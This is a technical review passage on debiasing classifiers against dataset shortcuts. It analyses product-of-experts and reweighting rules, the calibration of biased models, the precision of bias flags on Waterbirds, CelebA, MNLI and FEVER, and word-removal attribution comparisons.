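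The push also depends on how well the main model is doing. If both models give the true label 0.9 and split the rest evenly, the push is 0.006, compared with 0.10 in ordinary training. An example like the "never" pair would then have almost no effect on a main model that already solves it, with or without debiasing. But if the main model gives the true label only 0.1 while the biased model still gives it 0.9, the push is 0.33, compared with 0.09 in ordinary training with the weight 1 − b(y). The product therefore lets the main model keep learning from a flagged example that it gets badly wrong. A loss weighted by attributions could also take into account how the main model reached its answer, which the product does not.

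A weight also scales the gradient on every label by the same amount, while a product can treat the labels differently. In an experiment by Clark and colleagues, a token nearly rules out one label, and the biased model gives about 0.485 to each of the two remaining labels and 0.03 to the third. For an undecided main model, the product pushes the true label up by about 0.52, the other plausible label down by 0.49 and the excluded label down by only 0.03. The main model therefore learns mostly to separate the two labels that the token leaves open. The weight helps little because it is about one half on almost every example. On test data with random tokens, accuracy was 68.1% without debiasing, 70.4% with the weight and 77.3% with the product. Training on random tokens from the start gave 78.9%.

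### A product of experts in name only

The name "product of experts" doesn't guarantee that a method multiplies probabilities. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trains a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and gives each example the weight

weight = 1 / (confidence^λ + ε)

Here λ is 1.5, ε is presumably a small constant, and the confidence is the highest probability that the biased model gives to any label. The method divides each weight by the average weight and multiplies the example's ordinary loss by the result. This reweighting method is unusual because the weight doesn't depend on the true label. If the biased model gives the label "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 because of the word "nobody", the example gets the same low weight whether or not that label is correct. The method therefore lowers the weight of examples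 where the shortcut misleads, whereas the other rules keep or raise it.

The reported weights don't follow from the formula either. Mathew lists a weight of 2.74 at a confidence of 0.38 and 0.27 at 0.91, a ratio of about ten. The formula gives a ratio of 3.7, and dividing the weights by their average doesn't change that. Accuracy on SNLI was 89.1% with weighting and 89.3% with ordinary training, while agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The comparison of different values of λ is a simulation. These results are not good evidence about product of experts as Clark and colleagues defined it.

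### Correcting the dataset instead of judging examples

Down-weighting is meant to stop the shortcut from predicting the label across the dataset as a whole. Its best defence is that this doesn't require the weight on any single example to be correct.

Suppose a certain word appears in 100 examples, of which 80 are contradictions, 10 are entailments and 10 are neutral. A biased model that uses only this word should give contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each. Each example is then weighted by 1 / b(y), where b(y) is the probability the biased model gives its true label. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1.25 and every other example gets 10. The total weights are 80 × 1.25 = 100 for contradiction and 10 × 10 = 100 for each of the other labels, so the word alone no longer helps predict the label. Every contradiction gets the same weight, including those the main model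 would have solved by comparing the two sentences, so the method doesn't require identifying them.

The other rules do less well on this test:

| Rule | Weight of a contradiction | Weight of any other example | Share of contradictions after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Mathew, λ = 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 80% |
| 1 − b(y) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Liu and colleagues, λ = 6 | 1 | 6 | 40% |
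| 1 / b(y) | 1.25 | 10 | 33% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 16% |
| Deleting correct predictions | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The rules above 1 / b(y) leave some of the shortcut in place, and those below it create a new one by making the word evidence against contradiction. Deletion does this most strongly, which fits the reversal that He and colleagues saw on HANS. Mathew's rule reduces the influence of all 100 examples without changing their balance.

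A product of experts also passes the test. If the main model assigns equal probability to every label, each of the 80 contradictions pushes the contradiction logit up by 0.2, for a total of 16, and each of the 20 other examples pushes it down by 0.8, also for a total of 16. The main model therefore learns nothing from the word alone. It can still learn that "never worked" contradicts "worked", because that depends on both sentences. This helps when the task requires the shortcut word.

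Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, give the general argument for inverse weights. One of their datasets contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two ask the same thing. A classifier that knew only how often the questions occurred in the dataset, and how many other questions were paired with both, got 79.6% right, where guessing gives 50%. Zhang and colleagues imagine a neutral population in which such features are unrelated to the label. The dataset's makers draw pairs from it, decide each time which label they want, and keep the pair only if it has that label. If their choice depends only on the shortcut feature, then

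share in the dataset ∝ share in the neutral population × probability of wanting that label

Dividing by the last factor recovers the neutral population, so the weighted loss on the biased data has the same expected value, up to a constant, as the ordinary loss on neutral data. When the labels are equally common, the last factor is the label's share among examples with that shortcut, so the weight is 1 / b(y). To keep memorised labels out of the estimate, a classifier trained on other parts of the data predicts each example's probability.

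An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the view that individual examples matter little. They replaced every image in their Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group. For example, a misclassified waterbird on land could be replaced with any waterbird on land. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. When they instead removed all the waterbirds on water from the error set, accuracy fell to 80.7%. The mix of groups therefore mattered much more than the particular images. Waterbirds favours this result, though, because every image in a group has the same kind of pasted background. MNLI contradictions with a negation are more varied, since in some the label doesn't depend on the negation.

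This defence requires every label to occur sometimes with the shortcut, because otherwise no weight can restore the balance. In the example above, two thirds of the total weight falls on 20 of the 100 examples, so any wrong labels among them do a lot of damage. Most importantly, b(y) must be the probability of the label given only the shortcut, because inverse weights remove the predictive value of whatever the biased model used. If a biased model on Waterbirds is confident partly because it recognises the bird, the weights also make the bird's appearance less informative. The defence is therefore stronger for biased models with restricted input than for those that receive the full input, such as the ones that could partly tell young faces from old.

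### The independence assumption

Clark and colleagues derive the product of experts from a similar assumption. Let s be the shortcut and r the rest of the input, and suppose that s and r are independent once the label y is known. Then

P(y | s, r) ∝ P(y | r) × P(s | y, r), by Bayes' rule

= P(y | r) × P(s | y), by independence

∝ P(y | r) × P(y | s) / P(y), by Bayes' rule again.

The biased model supplies P(y | s). If all labels are equally common, P(y) is constant and drops out. To make the product match the data, the main model has to supply P(y | r), the prediction from everything except the shortcut.

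The independence assumption clearly fails when the shortcut is the whole hypothesis and the rest is the premise, because it leaves out the relation between the two sentences, which is what the model has to classify. In MNLI, each hypothesis is written in response to a particular premise, so the two share a topic and often words, even among pairs with the same label. Every premise comes with one hypothesis per label, so the premise alone doesn't help predict the label, and P(y | r) is one third for each label. If independence held, the product would reduce to P(y | s), and no model could do better with both sentences than with the hypothesis alone. But He and colleagues' BERT got 84.5% right with both sentences, far more than their hypothesis-only model.

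In practice the main model receives both sentences, so it can learn more than P(y | r). But it can also learn to compensate for the biased model's mistakes. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this by adding two tokens to MNLI hypotheses. In 80% of the examples, the first token matched the label nine times out of ten, and in the other 20% it was random. The second token showed which kind of example it was, but the biased model received only the first. It was far too confident when the first token was random. The main model could use the second token to identify these examples, and it learned to offset the biased model's error by lowering its own probability for the label that the first token indicated. Used alone on such examples, the main model gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%.

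Their remedy, Learned-Mixin, lets the main model decide how far to trust the biased one:

c(k) ∝ p(k) × b(k)^g(x)

The main model computes g(x) from the input. In this experiment g(x) was about 0 where the first token was random and 1.91 elsewhere, and the average probability for the indicated label was 34.5%. Accuracy on test data with random tokens was 75.8%, up from 71.9% with the plain product. The risk is that the main model can set g(x) to 0 everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues saw this on some datasets and added a penalty to discourage it, and they chose the penalty's strength on the test sets.

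### When the biased model's probabilities are wrong

If the weights depend on the biased model's confidence, errors in that confidence carry over to the weights. If the model gives contradiction 0.9 instead of 0.8 on the same 100 examples, and the other two labels 0.05 each, the inverse weights become 1.11 for contradictions and 20 for the rest. Contradictions then make up 18% of the total weight, so the word becomes a sign against contradiction. If the model gives contradiction only 0.6, their share is 57% and part of the shortcut remains. The model predicts contradiction at all three confidence levels, so it gets the same examples right each time.

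Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, prove a general version of this. They define calibration error as the difference between the probability the biased model gives a label and how often that label is correct among all examples given the same probability. They measure debiasing by how often the main model's answer matches the one that the non-shortcut features support. Once the calibration error exceeds a threshold, any further increase makes debiasing worse. The theorem assumes the same independence as the product of experts, and they state it for two equally common labels. The threshold tends to be lower when the right answer is uncertain, as it often is in language tasks.

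A second theorem explains some of the mistakes that debiased models make on ordinary test data. With two labels, an ideally trained main model rejects the label that is more probable given the full input exactly when the biased model assigns that label an even higher probability. Suppose contradiction has a probability of 0.7 given the whole pair, but the biased model assigns it 0.8 from the hypothesis alone. The main model learns the ratio of the first probability to the second, which is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.88 for contradiction and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 against it, so it wrongly rejects contradiction. These mistakes are more common when the biased model is overconfident.

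Xiong and colleagues therefore add a calibration step between training the biased model and using it. They try two methods. Temperature scaling divides all the biased model's logits by one fitted number, which makes its predictions more or less confident without changing which label comes first. Dirichlet calibration fits a linear transformation of the log probabilities, which is more flexible and can change the predicted label. The results for a product of experts, averaged over five runs, were:

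| Biased model | Test set | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | FEVER-Symmetric | 62.0% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Word-overlap features | HANS | 68.1% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| BERT trained on 2,000 pairs | HANS | 69.0% | 69.9% | 70.7% |
| Hypothesis only | Hard MNLI pairs | 79.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

The temperature results are better evidence about the role of confidence. Temperature scaling changes the biased model's probabilities but not its answers, so the same examples are flagged and any gain must come from the probabilities. The gains are small, and on HANS they are well within the variation between runs, but they are consistent. Xiong and colleagues tested inverse-probability weighting and two versions of the product of experts, each on six combinations of biased model and test set. Temperature scaling raised the average in all 18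 cases, by between 0.1 and 3.2 points.

Dirichlet calibration usually helped more, but part of its effect may have come from making the biased model more accurate rather than better calibrated. It raised the word-overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%. On FEVER, the biased model's accuracy rose only from 60.6% to 62.7%, while its calibration error, averaged over the labels, fell from 7.1% to 1.7%, so better calibration is the more likely explanation there.

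Calibration didn't always help. With Learned-Mixin, accuracy on HANS fell from 65.5% to 63.2% with temperature scaling and to 62.7% with Dirichlet calibration. The theorems don't cover Learned-Mixin, because its g(x) already adjusts the biased model's confidence. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, so calibration made it more confident and slightly lowered the main model's accuracy on ordinary MNLI, from 83.2% to 82.9% with temperature scaling. The improvements on images were inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people disagree less about whether a picture shows a bird than about whether one sentence entails another. By their first theorem, this would make calibration errors less harmful.

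## Checking the flags against known bias labels

Some datasets record which examples contain the shortcut, so we can count how many of the biased model's correct predictions are on bias-aligned examples. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu and colleagues instead counted how many examples in their biased model's error set belong to the worst group, on which an ordinarily trained model has its lowest test accuracy. Recall is the share of the worst group that is in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group.

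| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Worst group's share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, grouped by that label and by whether they mention a demographic, such as a religion. In all four datasets, the worst group is over-represented in the error set by a factor of 2 to 16. But a debiasing method flags the examples the model gets right, and judging those flags requires counts for every group.

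### Waterbirds, group by group

The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, according to the table in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026). A recall of 87.5% on the worst group, waterbirds on land, means the biased model misclassified 49 of those 56 images. If these 49 images are 19.1% of the error set, the set has about 257 images.

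Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group is in the error set. Landbirds on water make up 3.8% of the training data and are 6.97 times as common in the error set, so they account for 26.5% of it, or 68 images. The other figures in the table come from the same calculation. The counts could be off by an image or two because the published percentages are rounded.

| Group | Training images | Misclassified | Classified correctly |
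|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (aligned) | 3,498 | 4 | 3,494 |
| Waterbird on water (aligned) | 1,057 | 136 | 921 |
| Landbird on water (conflicting) | 184 | 68 | 116 |
| Waterbird on land (conflicting) | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| All | 4,795 | 257 | 4,538 |

Of the 4,538 images the biased model got right, 4,415 (97.3%) are bias-aligned. Flagging images at random would do nearly as well, because 95.0% of all the training images are bias-aligned.

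A correct prediction is weak evidence that an image is bias-aligned, because the model got 51% of the conflicting images right as well as 96.9% of the aligned ones. If a dataset had equal numbers of both and the model kept the same rates, only 65% of the flagged images would be aligned. A wrong prediction is much stronger evidence that an image is bias-conflicting. It raises the chance from 5% to about 46%, because the model rarely misclassifies aligned images.

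The biased model classified 123 conflicting images correctly even though their backgrounds suggested the wrong label, so it can't have relied on the shortcut for these. It must have recognised the bird or memorised the image. It may have done the same on many aligned images, so 97.3% is only an upper bound on the share of flagged images that the model classified using the background.

These counts also depend on when training stops. When Liu and colleagues chose the number of epochs and the other settings by average instead of worst-group accuracy, the main model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5% rather than 86.7%. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) used an ordinary model with a training accuracy of about 99%. A model with that accuracy on Waterbirds would misclassify about 48 images. Even if all 48 were bias-conflicting, it would still classify the other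 192 conflicting images correctly and so flag them as biased.

### When the error set follows the label

More than half of the images in the Waterbirds error set are waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because waterbirds are the rarer label, at 23% of the training images. A briefly trained model tends to predict the common label, so it misclassifies examples of the rare one whether or not the shortcut would have helped.

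The effect is stronger in CelebA, where the task is to say whether a celebrity is blond and the shortcut is gender. Blond women, for whom the shortcut holds, make up about 76% of the error set. Women who are not blond count as bias-conflicting, but the model classified nearly all of them correctly because "not blond" is the common answer. The same calculation as for Waterbirds shows that about 52% of the correctly classified faces are bias-aligned, compared with 55% of all faces, so a correct prediction makes an image slightly less likely to be biased in the sense the flag assumes.

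Part of the trouble is deciding which examples align with the shortcut. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, calculate that 24% of the women and 2% of the men in CelebA are blond. Someone who knew only a person's gender should therefore always guess "not blond". Gender changes the odds but not the best guess, so it is odd to call a dark-haired woman an exception to the shortcut.

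On CivilComments, the error set is nearly identical to the set of toxic comments. The recall and precision above imply that it contains about 11% of the training data, and 11.3% of the comments are toxic. For every demographic listed, toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the data. This ratio would be 8.8 if the error set contained all the toxic comments and nothing else. The biased model evidently classified almost every comment as non-toxic, so its correct predictions identify the comments with the common label and provide very little evidence about whether the mention of a religion influenced the model.

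MNLI has three equally common labels, so this explanation doesn't apply. The problem there is that the annotated shortcut, a contradiction with a negation word in the hypothesis, is rare. The error set contains roughly 60,000 of the 206,175 training pairs, and about 96% of these have no such word. Only about 7% of the flagged pairs (those the model got right) contain the shortcut, compared with 5% of all pairs. Many of the others may contain a different shortcut that the bias labels don't cover, such as word overlap.

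The flag does better among pairs with a negation. About 86% of the negation pairs the model classified correctly are contradictions, compared with 76% of all negation pairs. But the model also correctly classified nearly half of the 3,513 pairs in which the negation points to the wrong label.

### Later measurements

Garg and colleagues work out what an error set should contain if the biased model really follows the shortcut. Let ρ be the share of bias-aligned examples in a task with two labels, and suppose that the model departs from the shortcut's answer with probability ε. It then misclassifies a share ε of the aligned examples and 1 − ε of the conflicting ones. By Bayes' rule,

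conflicting share of the error set = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With the values given for Waterbirds, ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, 72% of the misclassified images would be bias-conflicting and 99.9% of the correctly classified images would be bias-aligned. In *Just Train Twice*, only 46% of the error set was bias-conflicting, mainly because the model misclassified 49% of the conflicting images, rather than the 98% that these assumptions imply.

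The assumption doesn't fit the experiments of Garg and colleagues very well either. After only one epoch of training on Waterbirds, their first model gets 18.6% of the worst test group right, but ε = 0.02 implies 2%. They warn that when one class is much larger than the other, even a small error rate on its easy examples can produce more mistakes than there are true minority examples. Something similar happens in the table above, where a 3% error rate on the aligned images produces 140 mistakes, more than the 117 misclassified conflicting images.

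A better biased model does not necessarily give more reliable flags. Ciranni and colleagues train their biased model only on generated images and use its right and wrong answers to identify aligned and conflicting training images. They report what they call very high accuracy, 89% on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ, the dataset of young and old faces. Calling every image aligned would be more accurate, at 95% on Waterbirds and 99.5% on their version of BFFHQ. If the 89% refers to all training images, about 527 Waterbirds images were wrongly identified as aligned or conflicting. Conflicting images would then be at most 31% of the images the model misclassified, even if it misclassified all 240 of them. The corresponding limit for BFFHQ is 11%.

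*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) tests a signal that doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. The hypothesis is that a fully trained model handles aligned images with one shared rule but fits conflicting images individually, so its predictions on conflicting images should change more easily. The method blurs each training image and selects it if the predicted label changes. On Waterbirds, this selected 71% of landbirds on water and 70% of waterbirds on land, but only 7% of landbirds on land and 4% of waterbirds on water. Because the last two groups are much larger, they still supplied 293 of the 462 selected images. The experiment used one dataset, one training run and one blur size.

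| How the method selects conflicting images | Conflicting images found | Conflicting share of those selected | All images sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of a briefly trained model | 49% | 46% | 94.5% |
| Errors of a model trained on generated images | not reported | at most 31% | 89% |
| Change of label after blurring | 70% | 37% | 92.4% |
| Selecting nothing | 0% | none selected | 95.0% |

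Selecting no images at all sorts Waterbirds more accurately than any of the three methods. Selecting nothing is useless for debiasing, but its overall accuracy is high because one kind of image is so common. The comparison mainly shows that high accuracy doesn't mean the flags are useful.

More elaborate scores have the same problem. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies self-influence, a method for finding wrong labels, to dataset bias. Self-influence estimates how much an example's own loss would rise if the model had trained without that example. The researchers selected the highest-scoring images, taking as many as there are conflicting images in the dataset, which makes precision and recall equal. Precision was below 25% on most of their image datasets.

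Precision also fell as training continued. Jung and colleagues explain that a mislabelled image contradicts everything the model has learned, whereas a seagull in a desert still has the features of a seagull, which the model partly uses. Precision improved when they computed the score after only five epochs of training with generalised cross-entropy. Keeping only images selected in three separate runs improved it by a further 16% on average. On BFFHQ, clear exceptions such as boys and very elderly women scored highest, and elderly women who looked younger scored lower. These methods therefore probably find the clear exceptions first and miss the ambiguous ones.

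### Lucky guesses where no labels exist

For the claims in FEVER, nobody has a complete list of shortcuts, so the flags can't be scored in this way. But the earlier estimate of a hypothesis-only model's lucky guesses works here too. The claim-only model of Schuster and colleagues reached 61.7% accuracy with three labels. If it knew the answer from a shortcut for a share *k* of the claims and guessed at random on the rest, then

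*k* + (1 − *k*) / 3 = 0.617

so *k* is about 0.426. Out of 1,000 claims, the model would know 426 and guess on 574, and about 191 of the guesses would be right. These 191 are 31% of its 617 correct answers. A method that flagged every correct answer would treat them as biased although no shortcut had led to the label.

The split into known and guessed is the same simplification as before, so the real share could be higher or lower than 31%.

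The harm also depends on the weighting rule. If the model deletes every correctly predicted example, it deletes all the lucky guesses. Under a soft rule, a pure guess gives each label a probability of one third, and the example gets the same weight whether the guess was right or wrong. That weight is 0.67 under the rule 1 − b(y) and 0.44 under the debiased focal loss with γ = 2. A soft rule therefore limits the harm, provided that the biased model has low confidence when it guesses.

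### Why inaccurate flags can still help

With flags this imprecise, the large gains on Waterbirds need an explanation. The derived counts suggest one, and they also suggest why removing waterbirds on water from the error set did much more harm than swapping images within groups. Counting each image in the error set 100 times, as Liu and colleagues do, changes how well the background predicts the bird:

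| Images counted 100 times | Waterbirds among images with water | Waterbirds among images with land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 2% |
| Full error set | 68% | 56% |
| Error set without waterbirds on water | 13% | 56% |

With the full error set, the background is much less predictive than before. Removing the waterbirds on water reverses the shortcut, so a land background predicts a waterbird. Swapping images within groups leaves every figure in the table unchanged, so accuracy unsurprisingly barely moves. The weight of 100 may also explain the removal result, since it suits the full error set but may be too large for the smaller one.

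A further test in the paper's appendix shows that alignment alone is too coarse a category for choosing replacement images. When Liu and colleagues replaced the aligned images in the error set with random aligned images, worst-group accuracy fell significantly. The replacement changes the balance of labels, because about 136 of the original 140 aligned images are waterbirds, compared with only 23% of aligned images in general. Replacing the conflicting images with random conflicting ones lowered accuracy only slightly.

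Perfect flags would not necessarily give better results. Liu and colleagues used the true bias labels to give extra weight to every bias-conflicting image and no others. Worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for *Just Train Twice*. A single weight for all conflicting images can't balance both the backgrounds and the labels. On Waterbirds, counting each of these images about 19 times would remove the link between background and bird, but only 23% of the weighted images would be waterbirds. The error set in *Just Train Twice* is imprecise, but it happens to raise the weight of the rare label as well. Ciranni and colleagues got almost as good results on Waterbirds without their filter on the error set, which also suggests that precision matters less than one might expect.

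If the proportions of the groups do most of the work, a method could try to fix them without a biased model. Idrissi and colleagues tested the simplest version, which samples every label equally often and ignores the shortcut. They tuned each method over 50 combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Equal labels |
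|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 75.6% | 82.9% |
| MNLI | 67.6% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 67.8% | 67.5% |

Ordinary training did much better here than in the original comparison, where it reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, so some of the original gain may have come from tuning. On MNLI, where the labels are already balanced, neither method made a noticeable difference. *Just Train Twice* clearly improved on ordinary training only on CivilComments, where equal labels helped about as much. We would expect this if the *Just Train Twice* error set is little more than the set of toxic comments.

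## Comparing which words the two models rely on

Bias labels can't show whether the main model uses the same shortcut as the biased model. For text, Amirkhani and Pilehvar looked for evidence of a shared shortcut by comparing the words that most influenced each model's predictions on the easy instances, which both models label correctly.

### Models and data

They trained the main model, BERT-base, in the ordinary way, once on MNLI and once on FEVER, and compared it with two kinds of biased model. One was a partial-input model, another BERT-base that received only the hypothesis in MNLI or only the claim in FEVER. The other was TinyBERT, a small pretrained network that received the whole input, which they trained with the settings used by Sanh and colleagues.

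All the comparisons use 9,815 validation pairs from MNLI and 19,997 from FEVER. The FEVER data is the version Schuster and colleagues used, with extra examples of claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

The easy instances make up 55% to 67% of each validation set. The analysis covers only these, so it leaves out flagged examples that the main model gets wrong, but there are probably few of those. If TinyBERT did as well on MNLI as Sanh and colleagues' small network, the easy instances (62.0% of all pairs) would make up about 93% of the examples TinyBERT flagged.

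### Scoring each word by removing it

For each easy instance, the procedure is:

1. Run a model on the whole input and record its logit for the true label.
2. Remove one token (a word or a piece of a word), run the model again and record how far the logit falls.
3. Put the token back and do the same for every other token. The list of falls is the model's attribution vector.
4. Repeat this with the other model and compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

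If z(y) is the logit for the true label, the effect of token j is

effect of j = z(y) on the whole input − z(y) on the input without j

A positive effect means that the token supports the true label, and a negative one that it counts against it. If the main model's effects are m₁, m₂, … and the biased model's are b₁, b₂, …, then

cosine similarity = Σⱼ mⱼbⱼ / (√Σⱼ mⱼ² × √Σⱼ bⱼ²)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors are proportional. It is 0 if the models depend on entirely different tokens, and it can be negative if tokens that help one model hurt the other. Multiplying all of a model's effects by the same positive number doesn't change the similarity, so it doesn't matter if one model produces larger logits than the other.

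In an example with invented numbers, the premise is just "worked", the hypothesis is "has never worked" and the label is contradiction. On the whole input, the main model's logit for contradiction is 5.0 and the biased model's is 4.0.

| Token removed | Main model's logit | Main model's effect | Biased model's logit | Biased model's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "worked" (premise) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
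| "has" | 5.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| "never" | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "worked" (hypothesis) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Only "never" has an effect in both models, so the sum in the numerator is 1.0 × 3.0 = 3.0. The main model's vector has length √(4 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 3, and the biased model's vector also has length 3. The similarity is therefore 3 / (3 × 3) = 0.33. If the main model's effects had been 0.5, 0.0, 3.0 and 0.5, the similarity would have been 0.97.

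### Choosing a threshold

A similarity of 0.33 is low, but the formula has no threshold separating "similar" from "different". To set one, Amirkhani and Pilehvar labelled 1,000 easy instances themselves, 250 for each of the four combinations of dataset and biased model. For each instance, they looked at the effects of the words in both models and decided whether the models had used similar evidence. They divided the similarity scale into 20 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them to cover the whole range.

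Both annotators labelled 40 of the instances. Their agreement was 90.0% with the partial-input models and 87.5% with TinyBERT, which is consistent with 36 and 35 matching answers.

Their judgements followed the cosine similarity closely. The usual measure for this is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), here the probability that a randomly chosen instance they judged similar has a higher cosine than one they judged different. A useless score would give 0.5, and the four values were between 0.925 and 0.974. They then chose a threshold for each combination by its F1 on the instances they had judged different, and applied it to all the easy instances:

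| Dataset | Biased model | AUC | F1 of the threshold | Easy instances | Handled differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Partial input | 0.974 | 93.4% | 5,381 | 1,723 (32.0%) |
| MNLI | TinyBERT | 0.965 | 94.0% | 6,090 | 1,973 (32.4%) |
| FEVER | Partial input | 0.969 | 94.5% | 12,627 | 3,794 (30.0%) |
| FEVER | TinyBERT | 0.925 | 90.9% | 13,328 | 6,599 (49.5%) |

By the same measure, the two models handled 68.0%, 67.6%, 70.0% and 50.5% of the easy instances similarly. The assumption that the main model used the same words as the biased model would therefore be right for about two-thirds of the easy instances in three of the four combinations, but only about half with TinyBERT on FEVER.

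The threshold's mistakes probably don't change these figures much. If it misclassified 6% of the similar instances and 6% of the different ones, a measured share of 32% would correspond to a true share of about 30%. The real error rates are uncertain because the labelled sample was spread evenly over the similarity scale and the full set of easy instances was not. Mistakes are most likely near the threshold, so the error rate in the full set depends on how many of its instances lie there. The F1 scores are also slightly optimistic because they come from the same labels used to set the threshold.

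More basically, the human check can't show that the attribution vectors correctly describe what the models do. The annotators judged the vectors themselves, so their answers show only that the cosine summarises two vectors much as a person would. Vectors that highlight sensible words don't necessarily describe the model correctly. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the words highlighted for three language models with the words people had marked as important on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. The overlap with the human choices had almost no correlation with how well the highlighted words preserved the model's prediction.

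### Which examples the models handled differently

One of these examples is the "never worked" pair, where only the main model used words other than "never". In a similar example from FEVER, the biased model used only a negative word in the claim, while the main model also used the conflict between "film" in the evidence and "podcast" in the claim.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar give further examples. In one MNLI pair, the main model used the contrast between "envious" and "glad", where the biased model relied on "don't". In another, the main model detected the conflict between "clean" and "left without cleaning", which TinyBERT missed. These examples show that the main model can use better evidence than the biased one, but because they were selected, they don't show how often it does.

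Whether the two models handled an instance differently also depended on its label. On FEVER, supported claims made up a large share of the instances handled differently, and refuted claims were the smallest group. The pattern was the same on MNLI with the partial-input model, where entailments correspond to supported claims and contradictions to refuted ones. For contradictions, the main model mostly relied on the same cues as the biased model. The paper suggests that debiasing methods should take the label into account, for example by down-weighting supported claims in FEVER less.

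This pattern fits what is known about the shortcuts. The shortcut to a contradiction is often a single word, such as "never", and two models that both use it will both have one large number at that word. The best-known shortcut to entailment is word overlap, which involves many words at once and which a hypothesis-only model cannot use. So if BERT-base correctly predicts entailment from overlap and the hypothesis-only model does so from the wording of the hypothesis, the comparison will accurately show a difference even though both models used a shortcut.

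### Shortcuts that single words don't reveal

Word overlap is also difficult to detect by removing tokens. Suppose a model predicts entailment exactly when every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If someone removes a word from the hypothesis, the remaining words still occur in the premise, so the prediction stays the same and the model seems not to use the hypothesis. Removing a matching word from the premise changes the prediction, unless the premise contains that word more than once.

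Real models follow such rules less exactly, and their small remaining effects may differ between models, so two models that both rely on overlap could have a low cosine similarity. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tests attribution methods only on shortcuts made of particular words, for the related reason that a score for each word suits these shortcuts better than it suits overlap or syntax.

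Repeated evidence causes a similar problem. When a hypothesis contains both "nobody" and "never", a model may still predict contradiction if either one is removed. Each word then appears to have little effect, even though the model depends on having at least one of them. The method misses this dependence because it removes only one word at a time.

### Leaving out the premise

When the biased model was a partial-input model, Amirkhani and Pilehvar compared only the tokens in its input. For MNLI, the similarity therefore covers the words of the hypothesis but not those of the premise. It doesn't measure whether the main model uses the premise, which is what distinguishes a careful answer to the "never" pair from a guess based on one word.

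The size of the effect is easy to work out. The partial-input model never sees the premise, so its effect for every premise token is zero. Including the premise would therefore leave the numerator of the cosine unchanged, as well as the length of the biased model's vector, but it would make the main model's vector longer:

similarity on the whole pair = similarity on the hypothesis × (length of the main model's vector on the hypothesis / its length on the whole pair)

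In the invented example, the similarity is 0.45 on the hypothesis alone and 0.33 on the whole pair. If premise words account for half of the squared length of the main model's vector, a similarity of 0.70 falls to 0.49. More pairs would therefore count as different at the same threshold. The shares of 32.0% on MNLI and 30.0% on FEVER may thus underestimate how often the main model uses evidence that the biased model does not.

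Part of the gap on FEVER between 30.0% with the partial-input model and 49.5% with TinyBERT may also arise because the TinyBERT comparison includes the evidence as well as the claim, which gives the models more words on which to differ. Amirkhani and Pilehvar attribute the gap instead to TinyBERT being a particularly poor detector of biased examples on FEVER, and they connect this with the weaker debiasing results that Sanh and colleagues got with it there. Both explanations could be true. On MNLI, the two shares are almost the same, so including the premise doesn't always produce a large gap.

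### Sentences with missing words

Removing a word can leave a sentence that nobody would write. Hase, Xie and Bansal argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) that this distorts attributions. A model has learned little about such inputs, so its reaction to them depends partly on its random starting values and on choices the designers made before training. The fall in the logit therefore also reflects these factors, in addition to what the model learned about the missing word. Hase et al. propose including inputs with missing words in training. When they removed between 20% and 80% of the words at random, this training improved accuracy by up to 22.9 percentage points.

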